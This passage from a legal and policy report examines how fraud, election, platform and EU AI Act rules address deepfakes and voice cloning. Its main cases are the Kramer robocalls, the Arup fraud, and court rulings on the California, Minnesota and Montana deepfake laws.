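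An industry group that traces illegal calls identified the carrier of Kramer's calls, Lingo Telecom, within ten days, although he had told the magician that nobody could trace them because the number was false. On 7 February, more than two weeks before the magician told his story to NBC News, Life Corporation responded to a subpoena by identifying Kramer as the client. Each company in the path of a phone call knows which company handed it the call, but a clip that strangers copy from one app to another may be much harder to trace.

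#### The fine

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids false caller information if the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongly obtain something of value. The FCC worked through the elements of fraud to show his intent. The calls made three claims that Kramer knew were false: that Biden had recorded the message, that voters had to save their vote for November, and that people could get off the list by calling the number shown. The FCC left out the element of reliance because the act punishes the attempt even if no one is deceived.

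Kramer said he wanted to warn people about AI. That may be true, but a motive for deceiving voters doesn't show that he had no intent to deceive them.

The FCC arrived at the $6 million fine by doubling its usual $1,000 per call, because the conduct was deliberate and harmful, and multiplying by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked. Counting all 9,581 calls would have made the fine about $19 million. The offence was using a false number, so this act would not have applied if Kramer had used the fake voice but called from his own number.

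Kramer can refuse to pay for now, because the Supreme Court held in June 2026, by eight votes to one, that an FCC fine binds nobody until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury, which owes no deference to the FCC's findings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that no interest builds up in the meantime and that the department has five years to sue, which in his case means until September 2029. The department won the full amount in such a suit against Scott Rhodes, a Montana man the FCC had fined over 4,959 calls with false numbers, as it announced in *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction Against Man*.

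#### The trial

Kramer admitted arranging the calls, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying a maximum of seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying a maximum of one year.

According to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025), Kramer's lawyers argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The national Democratic Party had moved New Hampshire from its early place in the calendar, and the state had voted early anyway. The lawyers also argued that Kramer hadn't impersonated a candidate, since the message didn't name Biden and Biden hadn't declared himself a candidate in that primary.

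Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can be sure which argument worked, but neither had anything to do with AI. If they persuaded the jury, Kramer was acquitted because of what counted as an election and who counted as a candidate, and prosecutors would have had the same trouble with a human impressionist. This is a problem for the view that existing offences are adequate for synthetic media, because a specific offence can have gaps that nobody notices until someone acts in an unusual way.

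#### The civil case

The League of Women Voters and three voters did better in federal court. All three voters had realised that the caller wasn't Biden and had voted, so an ordinary fraud claim would have failed for lack of reliance and loss. They sued instead under statutes that set fixed damages. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), each voter was entitled to $500 under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and $1,000 under each of two state laws. One of these requires recorded political messages to identify who is behind them, and the other forbids lying about where a political call comes from. The court tripled the total because Kramer had acted knowingly, which gave each voter $7,500.

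The acquittal did not affect the civil case, which involved different statutes and required the claimants to prove only that their claims were more likely than not to be true. The court also found Kramer liable under the Voting Rights Act for trying to intimidate voters. The November 2025 order bars him from doing the same thing nationwide, according to Insurance Journal.

The ruling against Kramer is a weaker precedent than a contested ruling would be, because he never appeared and the court took the voters' allegations as true. Courts disagree about whether private citizens can sue under the provision of the Voting Rights Act that the voters used, and this court assumed, without deciding, that they can. A defendant with a good lawyer would have contested both the allegations and the right to sue.

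#### The carrier

A carrier that puts a call onto the network has to attach a digital signature with a rating. The highest rating means the carrier knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo, alleging that it gave Kramer's calls the highest rating without trying to check.

The two sides settled in August 2024 for half that. Baker Botts' *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI* lists the terms, which include payment in four instalments, a compliance officer and a manual on the signing rules. In a statement quoted by the trade site Commsrisk, Lingo said the settlement contained no finding that it had broken any rule.

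The only party that agreed to pay a large sum was the telephone company, whose mistake was easy to describe and prove. Supporters of rules on distribution can take some encouragement from that. None of these proceedings was against ElevenLabs.

### What AI-assisted fraud costs

The FBI's internet crime centre counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That was about 4 percent of the $20.877 billion lost across all complaints. The average loss was about $40,000 for complaints that mentioned AI and about $21,000 for all complaints, though a few very large frauds could explain much of the difference.

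Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That leaves about $261 million for everything else, including calls like the one to the clerk.

A fraud enters the AI count only if the complaint mentions AI. If the clerk never finds out that the voice was a clone, the campaign will report an ordinary impersonation. The FBI said the AI figures might be too low, and the retirees' organisation AARP notes that many fraud victims never report the crime. The count also overstates AI's role in some cases, because some victims will blame AI for a good human mimic and some scams that used AI would have worked without it.

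The category is also much wider than deepfakes. A complaint can mention AI because a chatbot wrote the scammer's messages, so the figures can't show how much money a consent check on voice cloning would save. They also don't show a trend, because there is no earlier year to compare them with.

Private estimates are often more alarming. Lui and Miglionico's *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams* cites a 2024 survey by the company Regula in which half of businesses had experienced audio or video deepfake fraud, with average losses of nearly $450,000. Regula sells identity checks, so it has a commercial interest in high figures, and businesses that have suffered a fraud may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

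### Getting the money back

The best-known deepfake fraud on a company was far larger than any of these averages. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in the UK. The employee was suspicious, but then joined a video call and saw what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fakes. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). When Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim, it reported no recovery of the money.

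Every element of fraud was present in the Arup case, but the money had gone before anyone thought to check with head office. Quick reporting can make it possible to recover the money. In March 2025, a finance director in Singapore sent about $499,000 after a similar video call and reported it within days, and the police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the full amount.

A government can also decide that the victim shouldn't have to wait for the police. Since October 2024 the UK has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. The scheme works like this:

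1. The victim reports the fraud to the firm that sent the payment.
2. That firm normally reimburses the victim within five working days, up to £85,000. It may deduct up to £100.
3. It then recovers half of the reimbursement from the firm that received the payment.

The scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities, and only for transfers within the UK. A firm can refuse a claim if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, but it can't use negligence as a reason to refuse a vulnerable customer. A small British campaign that lost the equivalent of $40,000 might well qualify. Arup would not qualify, because it is too big and the money moved between accounts in Hong Kong.

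Nobody has to identify the fraudster or prove that the voice was synthetic. The receiving firm's half is a clever part of the design because fraudsters need accounts to collect the money, and the firm that opened such an account can look for signs that its customer is passing on stolen funds. Honest customers bear the costs through higher charges, and some of their legitimate payments are delayed because they look suspicious.

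American law is less generous. Federal rules protect consumers against transfers they didn't authorise, but they don't cover business accounts, and in any case the clerk authorised the transfer herself. In November 2025 EU legislators provisionally agreed on a middle course, under which payment firms would reimburse customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their own bank or payment firm. An online platform that leaves fraudulent content up after a warning would also have to compensate the firms that reimbursed the victims.

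Lui and Miglionico would spread the loss further by making software developers, platforms, financial firms and the creators of financial deepfakes share liability. They would also require developers and platforms to get a licence before putting software into use. They doubt that criminal law can deter creators, because investigations are expensive and prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. They also point out that the UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with fraudulent content but doesn't make them liable to the victims.

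Their case for including platforms is better than their case for licences. A platform that keeps running a scammer's advertisements after a warning has contributed to particular people's losses, and under the UK scheme the banks pay for those losses. A licence would burden small developers, as Howard warned, and it wouldn't have helped the banks notice 15 unusual transfers.

### Lies that these laws don't reach

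Some damaging fakes aren't about a specific person. In May 2023, an image that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and US share prices dipped for a few minutes. The image named no one, so no one could sue for defamation. Investors who sold during the dip may have lost money, but each would have had to prove that the image caused the loss and identify its maker. If the maker had bet on a fall in prices, prosecutors could have treated it as securities fraud. A maker who only wanted to cause alarm would be much harder to charge.

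The same gap exists in elections. If the people who made the attack advertisement had instead generated the voice of an imaginary official announcing that the polls had closed early, without cloning anyone's voice, the candidate would have no claim, since the recording isn't about her, and the voters would have lost no property. The American constitution makes it difficult to fill this gap with a general ban on lying. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours and refused to treat falsehood alone as a reason to deny speech protection. Legislatures have therefore written statutes specifically about elections.

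When a harm is small for each of the many people it affects, few of them have a reason to sue. The New Hampshire statutes were unusually helpful because they let every recipient claim a fixed sum without proving a loss. Otherwise, a voter who saw through the call would have had nothing to claim. Even so, only three voters sued, with the help of a national organisation and its lawyers. If each of the 9,581 calls had led to the same award that each of the three won, Kramer would have owed about $72 million.

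Legal remedies are also slow. The polls in New Hampshire opened two days after the calls, but the carrier settled seven months after them, and the FCC imposed its fine a month later. The criminal trial ended after nearly 17 months and the civil case after 22. Judges can issue emergency orders, but American courts are very reluctant to block publication of an alleged libel before a trial has found it libelous. The corrections that voters heard in time came from news reports on the Monday morning and from the former party chair, who spent the hours until the election telling as many people as possible that the message was fake.

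## Election deepfake laws and the courts

Most lies about elections fall outside fraud and defamation law. Since 2019, state legislatures have tried to cover some of these lies with laws on deepfakes of candidates. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 28 states with such laws by the end of 2025, and the total may be higher now. Most of these laws allow deepfakes that carry a disclaimer, but Minnesota and Texas ban them shortly before an election even with a disclaimer.

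Election deepfake laws almost entirely regulate use. They don't restrict voice-cloning tools and apply only when someone puts the result in front of voters. They have still been hard to defend in court. Federal judges reached the free-speech question in California and Montana, and both states lost.

### What goes into a statute

Every legislature has to settle the same handful of points, and these four laws settle them differently:

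| Part | Minnesota (2023, amended 2024) | California AB 2839 (2024) | California AB 2655 (2024) | Montana SB 25 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Anyone who spreads a deepfake or agrees to | Anyone who distributes or republishes it in an election communication | Platforms with at least a million Californian users | Anyone who sponsors or distributes an election communication |
| What counts | Media realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe | Digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record | Same as AB 2839 | Synthetic media showing a candidate or party |
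| Link to harm | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects, or to falsely undermine confidence in the result | Much the same as AB 2839 | Intent to injure a reputation or deceive a voter |
| Time window | 90 days before an election; since 2024 also before party conventions and during absentee voting | 120 days before an election, in some cases 60 days after | Same as AB 2839 | 60 days before an election |
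| State of mind | Knew or should have known (2023); knew or was reckless (now) | Knew or was reckless | Platform knew or was reckless | Knew or should have known |
| Consent and exemptions | Consent of the person shown | Parody and candidates' fakes of themselves, but only with a disclaimer | Parody | Parody, or anything with a disclaimer |
| Remedies | Jail, fines, loss of office, court orders | Lawsuits by officials or any recipient | Removal within 72 hours of a report; court orders | Civil and criminal penalties |
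| In court | No ruling on free speech yet | Unconstitutional | Overridden by Section 230 | Probably unconstitutional |

The legal definition of a deepfake can be hard to apply even when nobody disputes the facts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* reprints Minnesota's definition from an appeal ruling. It covers realistic depictions of speech or conduct that the person "did not in fact engage in". In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published an AI-generated video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking a line he had really given to a news site in an interview. He said the words, but not on camera as the video shows, so a court could decide either way whether it fits Minnesota's definition. California's definition isn't limited to depictions of people, so a fake video of ballots going into a shredder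 could count.

If the rival's supporters run their attack advertisement in Minnesota a month before the vote for mayor, they have probably committed a crime, because it sounds real, the candidate never agreed to it, and the people who commissioned it knew it was fake and wanted her to lose. The fraudster who calls the clerk probably hasn't broken this particular law, because he doesn't care who becomes mayor. The law doesn't cover the puppet, because nobody mistakes it for the candidate, or the film dubbing, because she consented to it. But someone who cuts out the puppet and posts only the audio may be guilty, even though the comedians are not.

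The state of mind a law requires matters most for people who share deepfakes. A voter who carelessly reposts a deepfake advertisement, believing it is real, arguably "should have known" better, so a law with that standard can apply to her. FindLaw, a legal information site, says Minnesota's current offence requires reckless disregard, although the appeals court was still quoting the looser 2023 wording in 2026. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* that Montana also uses the looser standard.

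An election deepfake law that applies only in the weeks before a vote limits the burden on speech to the period when a lie is hardest to correct. But it also lets a rival's supporters run a deepfake earlier in the year, and voters who believe it then will presumably still believe it on polling day.

Minnesota's remedies are the harshest. A first offence carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a repeat offence within five years carries up to five years' imprisonment and a $10,000 fine. A candidate found guilty forfeits the nomination or the office. California relied on lawsuits against speakers and deadlines for platforms. AB 2655 gave a platform 72 hours to act on a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. A clip that a candidate reported on the Saturday before a Tuesday election could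 therefore lawfully stay up until polling day.

Montana's law comes closest to regulating generation. *Montana*, a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists paying for the "production, creation, or distribution" of a deepfake among the prohibited acts. But the law applies only to election communications, so a company that sells voice cloning to the general public probably wouldn't be liable under it.

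### The Kamala Harris video

Most of the litigation arose from one video. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political comedy under the name Mr Reagan, published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X, which he owns, without mentioning that it was parody or AI-generated. Users reposted the video more than 240,000 times.

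California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and signed AB 2655 and AB 2839 on 17 September. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. X and the satire site The Babylon Bee filed separate suits, and all the cases came before Judge John Mendez in Sacramento.

### California loses twice

Mendez ruled on the platform law, AB 2655, first. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that he ruled against it on 5 August 2025. He held that Section 230 barred the state from holding platforms responsible for carrying videos they didn't make, so he didn't need to decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment.

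A removal deadline that starts when the candidate complains is one of the more promising ideas for regulating distribution. If Mendez is right, no state can impose one for clips like this, but Congress could, because it can amend Section 230.

California has asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit to revive AB 2655. X responds that the law would force platforms "to adopt a government-imposed system for regulating certain political content", according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Several free-market groups side with the platforms in Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF to California* (2026). The state filed its opening brief in January 2026, its opponents answered in March, and the appeal, No. 25-6138, appears to be undecided. The briefs concern AB 2655, so the ruling on AB 2839 will probably stand however the Ninth Circuit rules.

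That second ruling, issued on 29 August 2025, examined free speech in much more depth. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Mendez first found that AB 2839 was content-based because it applied only to certain topics, namely candidates, election officials and voting equipment. It also punished only fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result, so it banned a fake of the mayoral candidate confessing to theft but allowed one of her carrying a child out of a burning house. Mendez called this viewpoint discrimination, which American courts treat as worse than ordinary content discrimination. The law also treated speakers differently, since broadcasters could run a deepfake with a disclaimer, but Kohls could do so only if it was a joke.

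California defended AB 2839 as similar to fraud and defamation law, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez rejected both comparisons. Fraud law requires reliance and injury, but AB 2839 required neither. It also went further than defamation law by covering content that was only likely to cause harm, including harm to "electoral prospects". Mendez was most troubled that AB 2839 let anyone who received a clip sue, while defamation law lets only the injured person sue. A campaign's volunteers could therefore have sued comedians whose clips annoyed them in the weeks before an election.

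Strict scrutiny therefore applied. Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, citing the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, but he rejected the means California had chosen. He listed alternatives, including existing remedies such as defamation, privacy and copyright claims, as well as fact-checking, public education and counter-speech (replies that correct the lie). A state has to show that alternatives like these would fail, and in his view California hadn't tried them.

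This is the least convincing part of the ruling. Defamation law doesn't cover a fake endorsement, and a defamation judgment comes long after the vote. California's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X, and to X's chatbot Grok as solutions already in use, but that doesn't show that they reach voters in time. One man who shared the disputed recording of Mayor Bass in December 2026 said that AI tools had verified it. But under strict scrutiny the state carries the burden of proof, so it loses when the evidence on both sides is thin.

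The disclaimer for parody fared no better. AB 2839 required text so large that in many videos it would have filled the whole screen, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke". California offered to give up the font size. That didn't help, because what remained would have made satirists label their work while people who meant to deceive did not have to. (The legislature had intended to ban the deceivers outright, but the ban was gone by this point in the argument.)

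The judge also found the law too vague. A fake of a candidate calling for open borders may please her own base, so whether it hurts her depends on who is watching. California's changing position on the Harris video did not help its case. In 2024 the state argued that a voter could have taken the video for real. Later it argued that the law didn't cover parody like Kohls's. At the final hearing, the lawyer from the attorney general's office took no position on whether the law covered this video, so a comedian could hardly be expected to know.

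### Minnesota's law stands, untested

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law over the same video, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post. But in January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block the law while the case went on.

Minnesota's expert on why counter-speech can't keep up with deepfakes was Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor. He cited a nonexistent journal article that ChatGPT had invented while he was drafting his declaration. The court threw out the whole declaration, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). This could hurt Minnesota's defense if the law ever faces strict scrutiny, because the state will then have to prove that counter-speech can't keep up.

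X filed its own challenge to the Minnesota law in 2025. Judge Provinzino paused its constitutional claims because the Kohls appeal raised the same ones, but let X argue that Section 230 overrides the law, as internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains. On 2 December 2025 she dismissed the Section 230 claim because X lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to face a real injury. The law punishes only people who spread a deepfake intending to hurt a candidate or sway an election. X offered no evidence that it ever does so, and its lawyer admitted as much. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, Provinzino described the company as "agnostic about a user's motivation".

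X lost, but the court's reasoning is fairly favorable to platforms. A law with a demanding intent requirement will seldom reach a company that publishes everyone's posts without any particular aim for them. Minnesota's statute therefore applies mostly to individual speakers, regardless of how Section 230 turns out to affect it.

On 9 February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit decided the appeal by Kohls and Franson, again without reaching the constitutional question. It held that Kohls lacked standing because he labels his videos as parody. A reasonable person who reads the label won't believe that Harris said those things, so the video isn't a deepfake under Minnesota's definition. Franson did have standing because she had shared the video without a label. But she had waited sixteen months to challenge a law she had voted for, and the court thought that anyone who really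 needed emergency relief would have sued sooner. Her lawyers said they wanted guidance on the merits, but the judges replied that giving guidance isn't their job, according to an extract published by The Volokh Conspiracy.

The ruling decided only that these two people couldn't have a preliminary injunction. It did not approve the law, and Franson can still ask for a permanent injunction. The ruling usefully narrows the statute by excluding clearly labelled parody. That protects the person who applies the label, but someone else can still repost the clip without it.

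An older decision may pose a greater threat to Minnesota's deepfake law. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit struck down another Minnesota law, which banned knowingly or recklessly false statements about ballot questions. The state can argue that a forged recording of a candidate is different from a false claim about a school levy, but it will be arguing before a court that has already applied strict scrutiny to political lies. For now, the case against the deepfake law is on hold for possible coordination with X's case.

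### Altered photographs in Montana

Montana's election deepfake law was tested when Accountability in State Government, a committee run by former legislator Dan Bartel, mailed flyers showing AI-altered photographs of candidates with added pride flags and pronoun badges. Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices. One of them, Republican Jennifer Carlson, said the committee had meant to injure her reputation or deceive voters, which is close to the wording of the statute.

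The commissioner opened an investigation in April 2026, and the committee sued in May. Ibrahim reports that the commissioner dismissed the complaints on 20 August, a day before the court hearing, finding the mailers "humorous or outlandish" enough to be satire.

Judge Susan Watters proceeded anyway and ruled for the committee on 16 September. According to the summary in AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she held that the law restricts speech by content and viewpoint, and that it serves a compelling interest but isn't narrowly tailored to it. The ruling is preliminary, so she found only that the plaintiffs are likely to win.

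Two features of Montana's SB 25 should have made it easier to defend than California's law. It exempted satire unconditionally, and it let anyone publish a deepfake with a disclaimer. Despite the exemption, the committee spent nearly four months under investigation, including the whole of the June primary. The disclaimer rule also applied only to some messages. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), the law covered only deepfakes meant to damage a candidate's or party's reputation or to mislead voters in some other way. A pride flag may well hurt a Republican in a primary and help a Democrat in Missoula, so whether the picture counts as damaging depends on the recipients' politics.

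Watters protected only Bartel and his committee, relying on *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted federal judges' power to block a policy for everybody. The order freed the committee to run its general election advertising, according to Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, but another group that mailed the same flyers could still face a complaint. Mendez's order against AB 2839 also covers only the named plaintiffs. When courts block a law only for the plaintiffs, it most burdens people without lawyers. An organised committee can sue before publishing, while a retired teacher who wants to use a voice-cloning app to criticise the mayor will probably keep quiet, or publish and take the risk.

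### Why election lies are harder to regulate than fraud

A law against deepfake attack advertisements has to drop fraud law's requirement of loss, and usually its requirement of reliance, because nobody can show which voters changed their minds. But courts are comfortable with fraud law because of those requirements, so a new law has the most trouble covering the very harm that fraud law misses.

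Political speech poses a difficulty for the view that law should regulate deceptive use of AI-generated media and leave generation alone. That approach is attractive because it considers what a clip says, who published it and why, but courts are suspicious of laws that regulate political speech on any of those grounds. A law is content-based if it depends on what a clip says, viewpoint-based if it depends on whether the clip hurts a candidate, and speaker-based if it treats a broadcaster differently from a blogger.

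A consent check on voice cloning could apply to everyone's voice, whether a candidate's or a private citizen's, and whatever the message. A court might therefore give it only intermediate scrutiny, although the rulings so far don't settle that. The check would also stop a puppet sketch that used a cloned voice without consent before it was performed. It would block more lawful speech than a rule on deceptive use, yet it could face an easier test in court. People who favour rules on use often say they protect free expression better, and in most fields that may be right, but they can't count on the courts to agree when the rules cover elections.

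A legislature could fix a law's viewpoint discrimination by also covering flattering fakes, including the invented endorsement and the burning-house example. This would make the law fairer but also much broader, which would strengthen the other objection, that it is too broad.

### What might survive

Requiring proof that the speaker knew the recording was fake is not enough by itself to make a law constitutional. AB 2839 required knowledge or recklessness, and a court still blocked it. The Supreme Court also protected a deliberate lie in *United States v. Alvarez*.

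Mendez suggested some narrower laws that might survive a constitutional challenge. One would cover only false speech that causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It would have suited the New Hampshire case, in which a court found that the calls were an attempt to intimidate, but it would not cover the attack advertisement, which only misinforms people. Another would let only candidates harmed by unprotected false speech sue. The mayoral candidate could use such a law, but she could already sue for defamation, and she would still have to show that the clip had damaged her.

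His most useful suggestion is a law against provably false statements about when, where or how to vote. He cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who thinks a narrow ban on lies about election procedures might be acceptable but would allow no liability for lies about candidates and governments. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court also said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

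A law like this would fill a gap by covering cases such as an invented official announcing that the polls have closed early, where no candidate can sue. It would also cover the claim in Steve Kramer's robocall that people should save their vote for November, and careful drafting would avoid any argument over whether the primary was a proper election. Existing federal law is poorly suited to such cases. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message, and thousands of people sent the text. A jury convicted him of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote, but in 2025 an appeals court reversed the conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved that he joined a conspiracy. A statute that prohibited the lie itself wouldn't require proof of a conspiracy, and it wouldn't need to mention AI, since Mackey used ordinary images.

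Courts might uphold some labeling requirements. Mendez objected to the size of California's disclaimer and to its singling out of satirists and candidates. A short notice on every paid advertisement that contains a realistic AI imitation of a real person would avoid both objections, and voters are used to hearing who paid for an advertisement. But he also held that compelled disclosure outside commercial speech is subject to strict scrutiny, so a court could still strike down such a law.

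California's main reply was that these laws cover only media presented as an authentic record of something, and don't punish opinions or even false claims as such. The state also argued that the law's legitimate applications, to real fraud and defamation, outweighed the doubtful ones. Mendez answered that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time anyone applies it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group that supported California, offered a better comparison. It likened AB 2839 to laws against impersonating government officials and laws against using someone's image without permission. Courts accept both kinds of law, and neither depends on the impersonator's politics. The comparison captures how impersonation misleads voters, which the ruling treats too lightly. Voters can weigh a rival's claim that a candidate hid campaign funds knowing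 that it comes from a rival, but they have no reason to discount an admission in what sounds like her own voice.

EPIC conceded, though, that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than the laws it had in mind, and Mendez quoted the concession. A statute built on EPIC's comparison might instead forbid anyone to pass off a fabricated recording of a real person as genuine, whether or not the person is a candidate or the recording is flattering, and let the person imitated sue. It would cover the attack advertisement but not the puppet. Such a statute would resemble Ball's proposal on digital replicas, but without the exception for political speech that might have protected the advertisement. No court has yet ruled on such a law, and after *Alvarez* it is uncertain whether one would survive.

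### How much deepfakes have changed elections

The compelling interest that Mendez accepted rests partly on research presented by California's expert, who said that political deepfakes can change how people vote, keep them at home and lower their trust in the result. This is a weaker claim than saying that deepfakes have already done so. In New Hampshire, the best documented American case, the three voters who sued had all recognised the call as fake and voted. Biden, whose name wasn't on the ballot, won the primary with roughly 64 percent of the vote through write-ins. Some people may have stayed at home because of the calls, but there were 9,581 calls and the result wasn't close.

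Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined the cases that *Wired* had collected from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and much of the material was campaigning or satire made with AI. They judged that people could have made content similar to the deceptive half cheaply without AI, by editing real footage or hiring an actor. Media reports are a poor sample, because a fake that works perfectly may never be exposed, but the finding fits with an experiment by Barari, Lucas and Munger. They showed Americans an invented scandal about a senator in several formats, and the deepfake video was no more believable than the same story as audio or text.

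These results are evidence against treating AI fakery as a special danger to elections and against laws that apply only to AI. Bartel's committee could have added its pride flags without AI, using ten-year-old photo software.

Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 is the one people most often cite as having been decided by a deepfake. Two days before the vote, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia appeared to discuss rigging the election. It came out during the legally required quiet period, which made it hard for him to respond. His party had been close in the polls and lost by about five points. Other things also influenced voters that week, and no one can separate their effect from the recording's.

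The US midterms were held a month ago, too recently for careful studies. The record so far consists of incidents, such as cloned candidates asking for money, which the FBI warned about, and a phone line that mocked Nithya Raman in Los Angeles. The fake fundraising is fraud under laws that nobody disputes, while election deepfake laws were written for cases like the phone line.

National studies could also miss the races where a deepfake is most likely to matter. A small city's mayoral race may be decided by two hundred votes and have no polling and only one local reporter. A deepfake attack ad that swayed three hundred voters there would change who runs the city without showing up in any survey.

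## The EU's duties to mark and disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main rule on synthetic media, requires marking and disclosure but bans nothing. Article 50(2) requires companies that offer a generator to put a machine-readable mark in its output. Article 50(4) requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to tell their audience when they show it a deepfake, and sometimes when they publish text that AI wrote. These duties apply to a cloned voice in a perfume advertisement as much as to one in an election campaign, whether the clip flatters or harms the person imitated.

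Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. The European Commission explained how it interprets the duties in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued on 20 July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

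### What counts as a deepfake

Article 3(60) of the Act defines a "deep fake" as an image, audio or video made or altered with AI that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be ...". The definition doesn't cover text.

The Commission reads "existing" broadly, so a simulated person counts if someone like that could plausibly exist. A recording of an imaginary official announcing that the polls have closed early would therefore be a deepfake, even though it imitates no real person who could sue. A depiction of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not be a deepfake. This reading fits the aim of preventing deception, but it stretches the word, and a defendant will argue that "existing" doesn't cover a person who merely could exist.

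Under the Commission's reading of "authentic or truthful", content is authentic only if its source and the way it was made are what they seem to be. The Senate Republicans' AI video of Chuck Schumer would fail that test, even though the words were really his. Minnesota's definition leaves such cases open.

The test is how the clip would appear to the audience that the publisher could reasonably foresee, including children, elderly people and others who are easier to fool than the average adult. Nobody has to prove an intent to deceive. The publisher doesn't have to foresee every later audience, so the programme hasn't broken the rule if a stranger cuts the puppet out of the comedy sketch and reposts the bare audio.

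### The mark in the file

A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. The provider can be based anywhere, and the tool can be free. The website that cloned the mayoral candidate's voice has a provider in this sense. If the site's owner further trained another firm's system, the owner is the provider of a new system, and the other firm remains responsible for the original. Responsibility is easier to divide here than in American product liability law because each firm has the same simple task, which doesn't depend on what a customer later does.

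The marking duty covers synthetic text, images, audio and video, so the AI-generated sphinx must be marked even though it doesn't have to be labelled. The output must also be detectable as artificial, and the provider has to make a means of detection available, so a watermark that only the provider can read isn't enough.

The Act lists four qualities that the marks and detectors must have between them:

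- They must be effective, meaning that they let people distinguish the system's output from other content.
- They must be reliable, so that detection is accurate under normal conditions.
- They must be robust enough to survive ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks.
- They must be interoperable, or work across different companies' systems.

All of this applies only as far as it is technically feasible, given the cost and the state of the art. An EU provider doesn't have to use a technique that nobody has developed yet, which avoids one of Ball's complaints about California's AB 3211. The qualification also weakens the duty, and regulators may spend a lot of time arguing with companies about what is feasible. But a small firm can't use its lack of engineers as an excuse, because the Commission holds everyone to the same standard of feasibility.

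Some output needs no mark. The first exception is for tools that assist with standard editing, such as correcting grammar, reducing background noise or cropping a picture. The second is for tools that don't substantially change what the user put in. The Commission lists translation as exempt, but a summary needs a mark, and so does realistic speech in a particular person's voice. Someone who has lost the ability to speak can still use a synthetic voice to say her own words without a mark, since the tool doesn't change her meaning. The third exception is for systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The Commission also excludes computer code, very short text and some output that stays inside a company.

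Article 50's marking duty covers open-source systems, but a model on its own doesn't count as a system. An organisation that publishes only the parameters of a voice model therefore doesn't have to mark the model's output, although the Commission encourages it to build marking into the model. Anyone who turns the model into a public website does have to mark the output. If a fraudster downloads the parameters and runs them on his own computer, in practice nobody will add the mark.

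### The notice to the audience

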